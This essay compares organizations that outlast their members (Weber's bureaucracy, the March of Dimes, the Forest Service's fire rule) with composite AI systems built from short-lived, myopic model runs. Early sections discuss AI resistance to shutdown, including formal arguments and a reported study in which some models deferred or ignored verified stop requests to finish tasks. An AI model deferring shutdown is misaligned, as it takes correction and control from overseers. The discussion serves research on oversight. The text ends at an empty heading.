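# Organizations that outlast their short-serving members, and what they suggest about AI systems built from short-sighted parts

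## The question and the terms it needs

Many organizations last longer than anyone's membership of them. In a licensing office where twelve officials each stay for three years, about ten complete sets of staff pass through in thirty years, and the office may still apply the policy that its first staff wrote down. This can happen even if no official wanted a thirty-year result. They may have wanted a good appraisal, a quiet month or a posting to the capital. Several mechanisms could produce this continuity, and they require quite different things of the people involved.

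The puzzle now also applies to AI systems, because developers build them out of short-lived parts. A language model works in runs, in which it receives some text, works on it for a while and stops. A composite AI is a system that does long work by combining many separate model runs, tools and stored files. Each run is a component, with its own task, budget and end. Suppose a hospital wants to move its appointment records to a new database. One run reads the old software and writes a forty-step plan into a file. Another carries out the first step and notes what it changed, and a third tests the change and records two failures. The next morning a new run, with no memory of the earlier work, reads the notes and repairs the failures. After hundreds of runs, the records are in the new database, though no component worked for more than an hour. Coding agents already work in sessions much like these.

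The licensing office gives some reason to doubt that a system will be short-sighted, and therefore fairly easy to stop or redirect, just because each of its components plans only for its own hour of work. How strong that reason is depends on what kept the office to its policy, and on whether a composite AI contains the same thing.

### Short service and short sight

A service term is how long a member or component stays in the system. A horizon is how far into the future it considers outcomes when it chooses. The two are easy to confuse. An official who will spend two years in her present post and thirty in the civil service has a short service term in that post but can have a long horizon. She may refuse a change that would please her current chief because a promotion board might hold it against her a decade later. A clerk who sits at one desk for forty years and thinks only of clearing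 today's tray has a long service term and a short horizon.

So high turnover does not show that an organization's members are short-sighted. If short-serving officials sustained a policy because each expected a long career under it, their case is poor evidence about AI components that consider only their own task.

"Myopic" is a stricter term than "short-serving". A component is myopic if it chooses its actions to maximize the total reward over its own episode and gives zero weight to anything later. If the episode has T steps, and r(t) is the reward at step t, the component maximizes the expected value of r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T). By contrast, researchers usually model ordinary impatience with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γ to the power n. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 1,000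 steps away for about 0.004%. A large enough reward 1,000 steps away can still change an impatient component's choice, but a myopic component ignores rewards after its episode regardless of their size.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a design based on this property. The agent maximizes reward one episode at a time. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to the agent, because it could not raise the current episode's reward. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), presents the design as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

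The room matters as much as the cut-off, because without it an agent might find a way to act on the outside world that benefited it before the episode ended. The components of a composite AI normally have no such room, since they write files, run programs and send messages. The proof also holds only in the limit, for an algorithm too demanding to run in practice. The proof shows that a myopic agent can be indifferent to power in the outside world, but it doesn't cover what happens when many myopic agents share a disk.

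Myopia describes what a component aims at, not how long its effects last. A myopic run may leave behind a file that shapes the next two hundred runs, but it does not choose the file's contents to have that effect.

Real model runs have short service terms by construction, but they may not be myopic in this sense, because their horizons depend on what training produced. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) warns that developers who select systems by their performance have little direct control over the objectives those systems acquire. He adds that training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce non-myopic systems by default, though myopia may be easier to instil and check than subtler properties.

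### Why horizon matters to shutdown

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by those responsible for it. Soares and colleagues gave a fuller standard in 2015, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates as four conditions. The system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. This last condition matters especially for a system whose stored files change every day.

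The usual argument that advanced systems will fall short of this standard starts from goals. An agent that prefers some future outcomes to others can usually do more to bring about the ones it prefers if it keeps operating. If it understands its situation well enough to see this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its goal. Carlsmith stresses that nobody has to build in a survival instinct, because survival is useful for almost any other goal.

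Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, makes the argument precise. He imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. Suppose the chance of a press is g if the agent leaves the button alone and a lower number f if it tries to prevent a press. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably interfere in this way. For an agent that maximizes expected reward, the gain from interfering is (g − f) × (U − P), where U is the reward it expects if it stays on and P is the reward if it does not. Let interference cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, and let P be zero. With 10 units of reward still to come, interfering is worth 4 units. With 1,000 to come, it is worth 400, and the agent will give up any smaller amount of reward to interfere.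 Thornley proves more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button.

Another formal argument also depends on the agent's horizon. Krakovna and Kramar showed in 2023 that an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training is likely to avoid shutdown if every reward function consistent with that training is equally probable. Thorstad points out that the theorem behind their argument holds only when the discount factor is high enough, meaning the agent cares enough about the distant future.

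Thorstad criticizes all these arguments, at least as grounds for expecting catastrophe. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, so the conclusion depends on all the agent's goals and their weights. He also objects that the equal-probability assumption leaves out trained systems' ability to generalize from familiar cases to new ones. His most interesting objection is that an agent could prefer to continue and still prefer to stop once somebody asks, both because the request is evidence that something is going wrong and because the agent cares about such requests. His dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found than not eat it, but drops it when told to. I think these objections seriously weaken the step from "has some reason to resist" to "will probably resist when it matters most". The appeal of myopic components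 rests on a more modest claim that these objections don't affect, namely that an agent with no stake in later outcomes has no reason to survive for their sake.

This is limited comfort, because a myopic component can still lose reward if it is stopped partway through its own episode. If the reward comes only on completion, a stop at any earlier point forfeits all of it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on current models. The study inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave each model a way to verify that the request came from its operator. Over 63,000 trials with seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions with real developers. Depending on the setting, 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses put the task before the request, and another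 5% to 14% cited the work being nearly done. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then deferred it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

Such an explanation doesn't require a goal that extends beyond the task. But the evidence for it is thin. A separate model sorted the stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. More than half of the non-compliant responses on the software repairs included no reason, and the most common reason on the command-line tasks was suspicion that the request was fake. The low overall rates are also evidence against general defiance. The results do support the claim that resistance can arise within a single task, so even a system of perfectly myopic parts would not automatically be corrigible.

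Carlsmith expects myopia to weaken the incentive for deception and for gathering resources that pay off only in the long run. But people will want to automate their long-term projects, and he notes briefly that myopic systems can perform the sub-tasks, including generating a long-term plan. A run rewarded for a good ten-year plan will write one, even if it gives no weight to what happens in those years. Later runs are rewarded for carrying out the items, so the project can span ten years although no run looks that far ahead. Carlsmith also observes, in discussing specialized systems, that a suitably coordinated set of them can act as a quite general and agentic system. Together, these remarks describe a composite AI with a longer reach than any of its components, though he does not show that one would defend its plan against the people in charge.

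### Three tests

The claim that an organization "has a life of its own" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

Persistence means that the organization or system continues to exist while newcomers replace its members. A chess club may still meet every Thursday after all its founders are gone. The club pursues no distant outcome, and its members would let it close if the hall shut.

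Directedness means that a system keeps steering towards the same distant outcome and adjusts when something blocks it. For example, a committee of villagers who want a bridge may ask the county, then the national government, then a private donor. If the same six people serve throughout and disband when the bridge opens, the committee is directed but not persistent. It may not be resistant either, since the members might have disbanded at once if the village had voted against the bridge.

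Resistance means that outside attempts to change or close the system tend to fail because of how it responds. Tenants who barricade a building for a month and then drift away have resisted eviction, though they had no successors and no distant aim. An agency has not resisted anything if nobody has tried to abolish it, or if it survives because the legislature is deadlocked over something else.

An organization would be a close counterpart to the AI system in the shutdown argument only if it passed all three tests. Persistence alone is not a cause for concern, since even a nightly backup program persists in the relevant sense.

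### Mechanisms, and Weber's office

Five mechanisms recur in explanations of how organizations outlast their members:

- Member selection: who joins, stays and wins promotion depends on fit with existing practice.
- Population selection: organizations or routines that secure their own continuation become more common because the others disappear.
- Written procedure: newcomers follow recorded instructions, plans and precedents without knowing their origin.
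- Role incentives: a reward or penalty attaches to a position and faces whoever holds it.
- Transmission: newcomers learn a practice from those already present and pass it on.

These mechanisms require very different things of members. Population selection doesn't require anyone to intend anything. A role incentive can influence even a myopic member if the reward or penalty arrives before the episode ends. A later one, such as a pension, works only on someone who looks that far ahead.

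Most of the list already appears in "Bureaucracy", a chapter of *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968) by the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In Weber's account, the office is separate from the person who holds it. Duties belong to the position, and public money and equipment are not the official's property. The official owes loyalty to an impersonal purpose, whereas a vassal owed it to a lord. The work runs on files and on general rules that a trained newcomer can learn, and the salary goes with the rank. When a post falls vacant, somebody new fills it. Another English version, which a 2018 textbook prints as Weber's *Bureaucracy*, makes a much stronger claim at this point, that an office tends to continue under another holder even after it has fulfilled its task.

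Weber counts an established bureaucracy "among those social structures which are the hardest to destroy". He argues that its officials depend on it for their living and share an interest in keeping it going. The population depends on it too, because its work requires specialized training that no improvised replacement could supply, and chaos follows if the work stops. He also thinks habit (transmission, in the terms above) matters more than written procedure. If revolutionaries burn the files, he argues, officials and the public will still know how to follow the accustomed rules.

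An organization that is hard to destroy can still be easy to redirect. Weber's example is an occupied country, where the enemy only has to replace the top officials and the administration keeps working for its new master. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on undismayed. In both cases the administration persisted, but its direction was not fixed. But Weber also describes the political master as a dilettante facing experts, and officials as jealously guarding what they know, which would create real resistance to anyone who wanted the office to do something different.

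How far any of this applies to actual organizations is an empirical question. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry on Weber's work and its reception, emphasizes that he offered an ideal type, a deliberately purified model, and that later readers turned it into a description. The model also differs from the licensing office in a crucial way, because Weber's officials normally hold their positions for life. With careers and pensions to protect, they have long horizons and strong reasons to keep the apparatus going. Without life tenure, that part of the explanation weakens, and the organization's persistence has to be explained by its files, training and habits, and by the public's dependence on it.

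## The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

According to one version of Weber's text, an office tends to continue even after it has fulfilled its task. Few organizations test this, because few finish their task. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, nearly did. President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk unaided, founded it in January 1938 and chose his former law partner Basil O'Connor to run it. Its purpose, as quoted by Baghdady and Maddock in *Marching to a Different Mission*, was "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio.

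The money came mostly in small gifts, through a yearly campaign called the March of Dimes, which later gave the organization its name. According to the March of Dimes' own history (2010), it had 3,100 local chapters by the 1950s, almost all run by volunteers. PBS's *Polio Crusade* reports that by 1954 the Foundation was receiving nearly half of all American donations to health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health. Time's *Medicine*, a 1958 news report, put the Foundation's income over twenty years at $560 million. About 6% of that, $34 million, went to the research that led to Jonas Salk's polio vaccine.

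About 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in the vaccine's field trial in 1954, and the government licensed it on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. Polio cases in the United States then fell 86%, from an average of 38,700 a year in 1950–1954 to 5,500 in 1957, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Basil O'Connor*. The campaign had lost much of its urgency, although the disease had not disappeared and many earlier patients still needed care. Dron (2025) finds in *Defining preventable birth defects*, a history based on the March of Dimes archives, that contributions began to drop in 1954, before the trial's final results were available.

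### How the Foundation chose birth defects

In 1953, before the vaccine was ready, O'Connor asked Melvin Glasser, a social worker who had come from the Red Cross, to consider a change of course. The possible causes included geriatrics, mental health, arthritis, muscular dystrophy, dental health, the common cold and even juvenile delinquency. In Dron's account, the Foundation narrowed the list largely to suit its existing way of working. A new cause had to appeal to volunteers as childhood polio had, and to affect people of every region and social class, so that the Foundation could go on collecting small sums from many people. Glasser told O'Connor in 1954 that people often gave out of "fantasy hope", and that a cause needed only a slight promise that research might solve the problem, even in the distant future.

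The Foundation also paid for research on its own supporters. Between 1953 and 1956, Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research and the institute that ran the Gallup poll surveyed the public and interviewed chapter leaders and volunteers. The researchers advised the Foundation to build on public goodwill, stress help for children and keep scientific hope prominent. David Sills, a sociologist at the Columbia bureau, turned the study into a book, *The Volunteers* (1957). He found that most volunteers had joined because somebody, often a friend, asked them. Personal experience of polio was only one of several motives. Others included civic duty and, for some people, a liking for joining things.

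*The Volunteers*, an April 1958 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, highlights the closing chapter of Sills's book, where he asks what happens to an organization that has fulfilled its function. He compares the Foundation with four older associations that had to adapt to changed circumstances. If people belong partly for the company and the standing, they may stay when the purpose changes. The Foundation tested this three months after the review appeared, when it took on a new purpose.

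On 22 July 1958, at the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York, O'Connor announced a program covering birth defects and juvenile arthritis as well as polio. His staff had seen a serious objection. For years the Foundation would have to refuse care to most children with congenital malformations, because medicine could do little for those with mental deficiencies or several malformations at once. They also feared the subject would repel donors, and preferred to speak of "assuring more nearly perfect children". A Foundation publicist reportedly coined the term "birth defects", which was milder than the medical vocabulary and covered far more children.

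The Foundation could have chosen differently. In an oral history held by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, recalls that on the day of the vaccine announcement O'Connor called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said the Foundation was considering it. She urged him to take it up and thought it a great shame that he did not. When asked what had changed his mind, she said she didn't know.

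O'Connor led the Foundation from 1938 until his death in 1972, and by 2010 it had had only four presidents. A volunteer might spend one evening a year collecting dimes from neighbours, but O'Connor had served for twenty years when he chose the new cause and had been planning the change for five. The case shows that volunteers with brief duties can sustain an organization while somebody else looks ahead. It is much weaker evidence that an organization can redirect itself when nobody in it does so.

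### When the means become the end

Sociologists have terms for two ways an organization's purpose can change. In goal displacement, procedures that began as means become ends in themselves, so people focus on running the organization properly and lose sight of what it was for. In goal succession, the organization adopts a new goal because it has achieved the old one or can no longer pursue it. Sills discusses both in an encyclopedia article, *Voluntary Associations* (1968).

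Robert Michels gave the classic argument for displacement in *Political Parties* (1911), with the German Social Democrats as his main example. Thousands of workers cannot meet every week to run a campaign, so they delegate the work. The people who do it full time soon know the law, the accounts and the rules of procedure better than the members who should supervise them, and they control the party's newspapers and funds. A metalworker who becomes a party secretary also gains an income and a position that he would lose if the members voted him out or the state suppressed the party, so he grows cautious about anything that might endanger the organization, including the revolution that its founders wanted.

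This incentive comes with the role and requires only modest foresight, since an official who thinks no further than next year's party congress still has a reason to be careful. Some of the evidence in *Voluntary Associations* fits Michels well. In the Detroit area, 63% of adults belonged to some association, but only 28% of those members had given any time to one in the previous three months, which leaves most decisions to a few people. John Tsouderos followed ten associations over time and found that expenditure, property and the number of administrative employees kept rising slowly after membership began to fall.

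Michels overstated the tendency when he called it an iron law. Reinhard Bendix objected in 1947 that a small group can impose its own idea of success only while the members disagree about what success is. Seymour Martin Lipset studied a labour union that its members controlled democratically, though he concluded that most unions could not manage this most of the time. He added that even a dictatorial union usually protects workers better than no union. Rule by a few officials therefore doesn't by itself show that an organization has abandoned its purpose.

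In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), Robert Merton argues that an organization that handles many similar cases needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards those who do. In time the staff come to value the rules for their own sake. When a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee, the staff apply the rules anyway, and the discipline that usually serves the organization's purpose defeats it. Merton thought that promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension strengthened this habit, but once a clerk has it, she needs no foresight to act on it. Of the two arguments, Merton's depends less on what members want from the future.

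If goal displacement drives members out, it can also weaken the organization. In her master's thesis, *Voluntary Associations*, Huffman (1976) tested Sills's explanation of why members leave. She surveyed the 1969–1974 membership of a Dallas charity for people with intellectual disabilities, and her results supported linking the loss of members to bureaucracy, minority rule and goal displacement. A survey of one charity cannot establish whether these problems came before the loss of members, and people who are about to leave may judge an organization more harshly.

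Neither Michels's account nor Merton's fits the Foundation very well. On Merton's account, staff who had come to value the old procedures for their own sake would have gone on collecting for polio. On Michels's, officials who put the organization's safety first would have had little reason to finance a vaccine that threatened its income, yet the Foundation financed it. Afterwards its leaders kept the methods and changed the purpose. The 1959 campaign still used appealing, well-dressed poster children, but one of them, Jeffrey Reil, had been born with an open spine. Goal succession is the better term, although the old methods strongly influenced the choice of the next goal.

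### Movements that shrank, stayed or closed

Unlike the March of Dimes, the Townsend movement never achieved its goal. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed during the Depression that the government pay every retired American over sixty $200 a month, on condition that they spend it within the month. Congress never adopted the plan, and the movement lost its audience as the Depression ended and private pensions spread. According to Sheldon Messinger's 1955 study, as summarized in *Voluntary Associations*, the remaining organization turned to recreation for the elderly and retail sales to keep itself going. This is the clearest case of self-preservation in the group, but recruiting failed and membership fell sharply.

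The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, faced a different difficulty. Its original members were largely middle-class and upper-middle-class women who wanted poorer people to give up drinking. When drinking became respectable in the middle class, the union did not soften its message. Joseph Gusfield found in 1955 that it had turned to moral indignation at the new middle class, and that its membership had shifted towards the lower-middle and lower classes. The union had not shrunk, but Sills counts it among the unsuccessful organizations because its influence had waned. An organization can thus survive and keep to its message while losing any prospect of achieving its goals.

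The American Anti-Slavery Society dissolved in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment had barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. It had split over policy some twenty years before the Emancipation Proclamation, and its members disagreed again about what their goal required when slavery ended in 1865. William Lloyd Garrison, its best-known leader, proposed dissolving it then, but the majority refused because freed people still lacked the vote, and Wendell Phillips took over the presidency. The members eventually closed the society even though a determined organizer could have found further work in the South for decades.

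Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash brought cases like these together in their 1966 article "Social Movement Organizations" and argued that an organization with a specific goal is more likely to vanish after success than one with broad aims. The Anti-Slavery Society fits this pattern, but the Foundation, which had a single disease in its name, does not. Two other propositions in the article help explain the exception. Organizations with their own ties to supporters should outlast success more often than those created by another organization, and the Foundation had thousands of chapters. Members who enjoy the company and standing that membership brings should also be slower to leave than those who come only for the cause. Most of Sills's volunteers had joined because somebody asked them, whereas abolitionists had suffered socially for years for belonging.

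Zald and Ash treat decline separately from success. A movement depends on how many people sympathize with it, and the Townsend clubs lost their sympathizers without winning the pension they wanted. A movement that tries to change individuals and demands a lot of its members is less affected by public opinion, which may be why the temperance union kept its size.

These propositions sort the cases sensibly, but Zald and Ash based them partly on the same case studies, so the fit is not an independent test. Sociologists also tend to write about organizations with eventful histories. Counts of how many public agencies survive, discussed later in this report, are less affected by that bias.

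### Self-preservation or a sensible reuse

The case for self-preservation is that O'Connor and his staff had an organization first and then looked for a problem to suit it. Dron does not list closing down among the options. O'Connor expected reporters to ask whether the program was so broad that it amounted to a blank check. Dron also observes that birth defects proved even harder to eliminate than polio, which ensured that the program would last. Later events support this. In 2003 the organization began a campaign to cut the rate of premature birth by at least 15% by 2010. The rate kept rising, and in 2008 the organization extended the campaign to 2020.

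But a national network of chapters was useful to sick children whatever the motives of the people who kept it together. A new charity for birth defects would have needed years to build an equivalent. Most public comment on the change was favourable, and donors were free to stop giving. *The March of Dimes Foundation*, a history from Arizona State University, credits the charity with funding Robert Guthrie, who developed the newborn blood test for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that can damage the brain. The argument is weaker for arthritis, because another charity was already working on it. *Time* described the dispute between the two as a fight over which had the franchise.

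The two readings are compatible. Planners can want their organization both to survive and to do good, and in 1958 roughly the same decision served both aims. The aims would have conflicted if the best available use of the money had required the chapters to close. O'Connor's remark about mental health suggests that a milder conflict may have arisen, since he passed over the problem he had called the greatest. But the surviving explanation has too little detail to show that fundraising was the deciding reason.

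The Foundation was highly persistent. It kept its president, its volunteers and much of its method through the change, and it still exists. Its directedness is more complicated. For its first seventeen years it worked towards a distant outcome, and it began paying for research on the virus when little was known about polio. It stopped working towards that outcome because the outcome had largely arrived. After 1958 the organization continued with a different aim, which its leaders had chosen deliberately.

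The Foundation had little need to resist being shut down, because nobody with the power to close it tried to. Its leaders declined to join the United Fund, a pooled appeal for many charities, and rivals complained about its expansion, but these were disputes over money and territory. The nearest thing to a shutdown threat was that donors might lose interest. The leaders responded by finding out what donors would support and choosing a cause and vocabulary that would appeal to them. This is a mild way to influence the people who can stop you, and an ordinary one for a charity, since every donor remained free not to give.

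## The US Forest Service and its transferred rangers

In the 1950s the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests, moved its district rangers every two or three years. Yet these local managers handled similar cases in much the same way, even when they worked far apart. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tried to explain why in *The Forest Ranger* (1960), a study of five rangers, each in a different part of the country.

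Kaufman began with the reasons to expect rangers to drift apart. *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on his book, sets them out. A ranger worked far from his superiors and had difficulty communicating with them. He dealt constantly with local firms that wanted the forest's resources, and he had preferences of his own. In time he might "go native" and care more about his neighbours' wishes than the Service's. For example, a ranger who has to cut a rancher's grazing allotment may also sit near him in church every Sunday.

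### How the Service made rangers alike

The Service's control over a ranger began with recruitment, when it looked for people able and willing to carry out headquarters' decisions. According to the Forest History Society's *New Faces, Changing Values* (2018), the foresters and engineers who led the agency were white men, usually from middle-class, rural and conservative families. They had trained in one of 27 forestry programs, all of which emphasized timber production and required little knowledge of a forest's other uses. This training narrowed the choices a newcomer would consider even before he started work, because a man trained to grow timber will tend to see an old stand of trees as overdue for harvest.

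Training inside the Service also gave foresters a common language and a strong sense of belonging. Older managers had typically joined between the ages of 19 and 24, and colleagues joked that they were green-blooded. A young forester who had absorbed this culture often didn't need orders because he already wanted to do what they required.

The *Forest Service Manual* covered the cases that training did not settle. Kaufman called its contents "preformed" decisions. Headquarters worked out in advance what to do in each kind of situation, so the ranger had only to decide which kind he was facing and follow the steps. A newcomer could make most of his choices this way without knowing why anyone had written the instructions. The first manual fitted in a shirt pocket, but by Kaufman's time it filled several loose-leaf binders and covered everything from large timber sales to office supplies. According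 to Apple's (1997) summary of Kaufman in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests*, rangers adapted the instructions to local conditions and felt that they had a lot of discretion, though their superiors generally approved of what they did.

Rangers also filed reports and kept work diaries. The diaries mainly let superiors see whether a ranger had departed from policy, whereas progress files for AI agents show the next worker where to resume. A ranger who wanted to do a neighbour a favour had to write it down or falsify the record. Inspections made falsifying riskier, because an inspector could compare the record with the forest.

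The Forest Service promoted from within, so the people judging a forester had themselves risen by fitting in. A forester who questioned the agency's methods might get a reputation as a troublemaker. His family could be judged too. Bob Wolf, a retired forester, recalled that his first efficiency rating was excellent except for a remark that his wife was not very sociable. She had missed the teas given by the ranger's wife because she worked in a hospital sixty miles away.

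### Why transfers strengthened the centre

Frequent transfers of local managers increased the Forest Service's control over its districts. The simplest reason is that each successor acted as an extra inspector. He inherited the files, the forest and the neighbours' expectations, and had no reason to conceal what the last man had done.

Transfers also led rangers to become loyal to the Service rather than to a town. Gerald Williams, a historian at the Service, says that mobility weakened a ranger's ties to any one community, so that his decisions would follow national priorities. Each move took the family away from its friends and surroundings. In Apple's summary of Kaufman, the Service became the only constant in a life that was otherwise always changing. Marian Leisz, a forester's wife, remembered that after the first move or two, every new station had somebody they already knew.

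District clerks, usually women, stayed when rangers transferred and briefed each new ranger on local issues. Gertrude Becker served for 46 years under ten rangers, an average of 4.6 years each. She said the last one took her twelve years to get "squared away", so some postings were much longer than the official pattern suggests. In California's Sierra forest, Julia Shinn kept working as a clerk after her husband retired as supervisor in 1911, and his replacement had to tell the rangers to bring their problems to him instead of her. Some of the districts' continuity came from clerks like these teaching newcomers, but Kaufman gives them little credit in his list of devices for controlling rangers.

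Klaus Abbink, an economist then at the University of Bonn, tested the idea that rotation weakens local ties in a laboratory experiment. The German government had recently ordered regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption, and he wanted to know whether it would work. He published the experiment in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, and an earlier version, *Staff Rotation* (1999), gives the details.

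In each of thirty rounds, the experiment paired a "firm" with an "official", though the instructions used neutral labels and never mentioned bribery. The firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer the official between 1 and 9 talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the offer, but both players faced a 0.3% chance of losing all their earnings and leaving the game. She then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants.

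The favour therefore cost the official 6 talers. If she cared only about the current round, she would keep the bribe and decide honestly, and a firm that expected this would offer nothing. An official who will meet the same firm again has a reason to grant the favour, because the firm may then bribe her again.

In an earlier experiment, eighteen pairs had stayed together for all thirty rounds. Abbink ran three new sessions of 18 people and re-matched them at random every round. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials also reciprocated less often when they received an offer.

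Later experiments support rotation's effect on officials more consistently than its effect on firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries reciprocated less often with strangers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation reduced the acceptance of bribes and the number of harmful decisions, but did not reduce the proportion of firms that offered bribes.

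In Abbink's experiment, rotation disrupted bargains between officials and the people they deal with, which supports one part of Kaufman's explanation. The experiment could not test the other part, that transfers make rangers loyal to headquarters, because its participants had no headquarters. Abbink also rotated participants more thoroughly than any real agency rotates its staff, and students playing for an hour do not lose local knowledge as a transferred ranger does.

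### Picking people or moulding them

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model, which fits the Service's recruitment well. Jackson and Chung (2008) discuss it in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. It is a detailed account of what this report calls member selection. In the model, people apply to organizations whose members resemble them, organizations choose applicants who resemble their members, and those who don't fit leave. If this cycle repeats, the members become more alike even if nobody intends it.

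The evidence for the model is mixed. *Some Differences Make a Difference* (1991) followed 93 top management teams in bank holding companies for four years and found that more varied teams had higher turnover, as the attrition step predicts. *Do People Make the Place?* found weaker support for the attraction step. It studied people choosing between job offers from two organizations, and those who chose different organizations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process* (Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones, 1998) studied 681 people in five organizations. It found that the relationship between personality and wanting to leave depended on both the organization and the occupation, so there may be no single type of misfit.

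Similar work can also make people similar. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, 2025) describes how people move towards jobs that suit their traits and how jobs develop the traits they require. Either process could explain what research on rangers has found. Brown and Harris (1992) describe earlier work which found that district rangers shared similar values and remained committed to the Service's traditional goals. The researchers attributed this to hiring from one profession, promoting from within and transferring people regularly, which they said kept anyone sympathetic to environmental groups from rising.

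This ambiguity matters to a reformer. Hiring a different kind of recruit should change the Service if it mainly picked people who already thought alike, but if it mainly shaped how its recruits thought, the new ones would soon think like foresters too.

### The 10 a.m. rule

The Service's fire policy shows how long a doctrine could survive these staff changes. In the 1920s, the Service tried to limit firefighting costs and often let fires burn on land it considered low in value. After several disastrous fire seasons, its regional foresters and research directors met in April 1935 and unanimously recommended the opposite. On 7 May the chief, Ferdinand Silcox, ordered the prompt suppression of all fires in dangerous weather. A crew that could not control a fire in the first work period was to plan each day's attack to gain control before ten o'clock the next morning.

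Earl Loveridge, an assistant chief, published the letter and the reasons for it in *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service* (1944). One reason for adopting a fixed rule was turnover. Many of the people protecting the forests were short-term employees, each of whom probably had a different idea of what was valuable or dangerous, so the conference thought it unwise to rely wholly on their discretion. It compared them with sailors a former chief had seen testing an anchor chain. The crew tapped every link with a hammer each time the anchor came up, even if they had tested it a few hours earlier, because the captain allowed no exceptions.

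Evidence supported the rule. In a five-year trial in the Southwest, prompt suppression cut the average area burned from 18,146 acres a year to 6,290, at slightly lower cost. After 1935, the yearly average across the western regions fell from 455,340 acres to 141,975. Loveridge admitted that better weather, more roads and extra workers from the Depression-era Civilian Conservation Corps had contributed, and that nobody could say how much the policy had helped.

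He also complained that people had misunderstood it. Silcox's letter allowed spending to vary with the value of the land and acknowledged that no fixed rule could cover every case. A longer letter of instructions followed that month, and many readers thought it took the policy to an extreme. The doctrine that spread was simpler and stricter than the original. In 1940, the Service began using smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, to reach remote fires that crews on foot could not reach in time (Smith 2014). The agency kept its aim and found another way to pursue it, which is an example of directedness as this report uses the term.

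Research in the South had shown by the late 1920s that low-intensity fires could be useful, which was early evidence against the rule. Ashley Schiff reported in 1962 that agencies had been reluctant to promote research or release results that might weaken the campaign against fire. The Service began to allow some fires to burn only in 1971 and abandoned the rule in 1978, according to KPBS's *What is the 10 a.m. rule?* (2026). If each posting lasted three years, a district would have had about fourteen rangers during the rule's 43 years.

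By then it was hard to ignore that decades of suppression had let dead wood and undergrowth accumulate, so the fires that escaped burned hotter and faster. Arno (2018), in *Slow Awakening*, emphasizes the growing knowledge of fire ecology, while Colorado Politics' *Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026) reports that the rule had also become financially unsustainable. The National Park Service had changed its fire policy ten years earlier, so agencies did not all act on the same knowledge at the same speed.

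The incentives to put fires out remained after the Forest Service dropped the written rule. A 1987 plan allowed managers on the Flagstaff district in Arizona to let some natural fires burn, but they did not do so until 2009. An official who lets a fire burn may be blamed if it escapes. If she puts it out, the extra fuel becomes a problem years later, probably for somebody else. Bobbie Scopa, who spent 45 years in firefighting, told The Nevada Independent (*Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns*) that anyone who deliberately leaves a fire burning will "own every bad thing that can happen". The job's incentive to put fires out affects even someone who looks only a few weeks ahead, and transfers make the later fuel problem easier to ignore.

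In April 2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins directed agency leaders to use a "full suppression" strategy, and in July the Service's chief told Congress that every fire had one. Some veterans interviewed for The Daily World's *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk* (2026) see this as the 10 a.m. policy returning, although officials have not used that name. The instruction came from political leaders after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, and it reversed what Scripps News' *Full suppression* (2026) describes as a trend of several decades, so it does not prove that the old doctrine had survived inside the agency. The reversal looks more like Weber's occupied country, where a change at the top redirects the administration below.

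### What changed the agency

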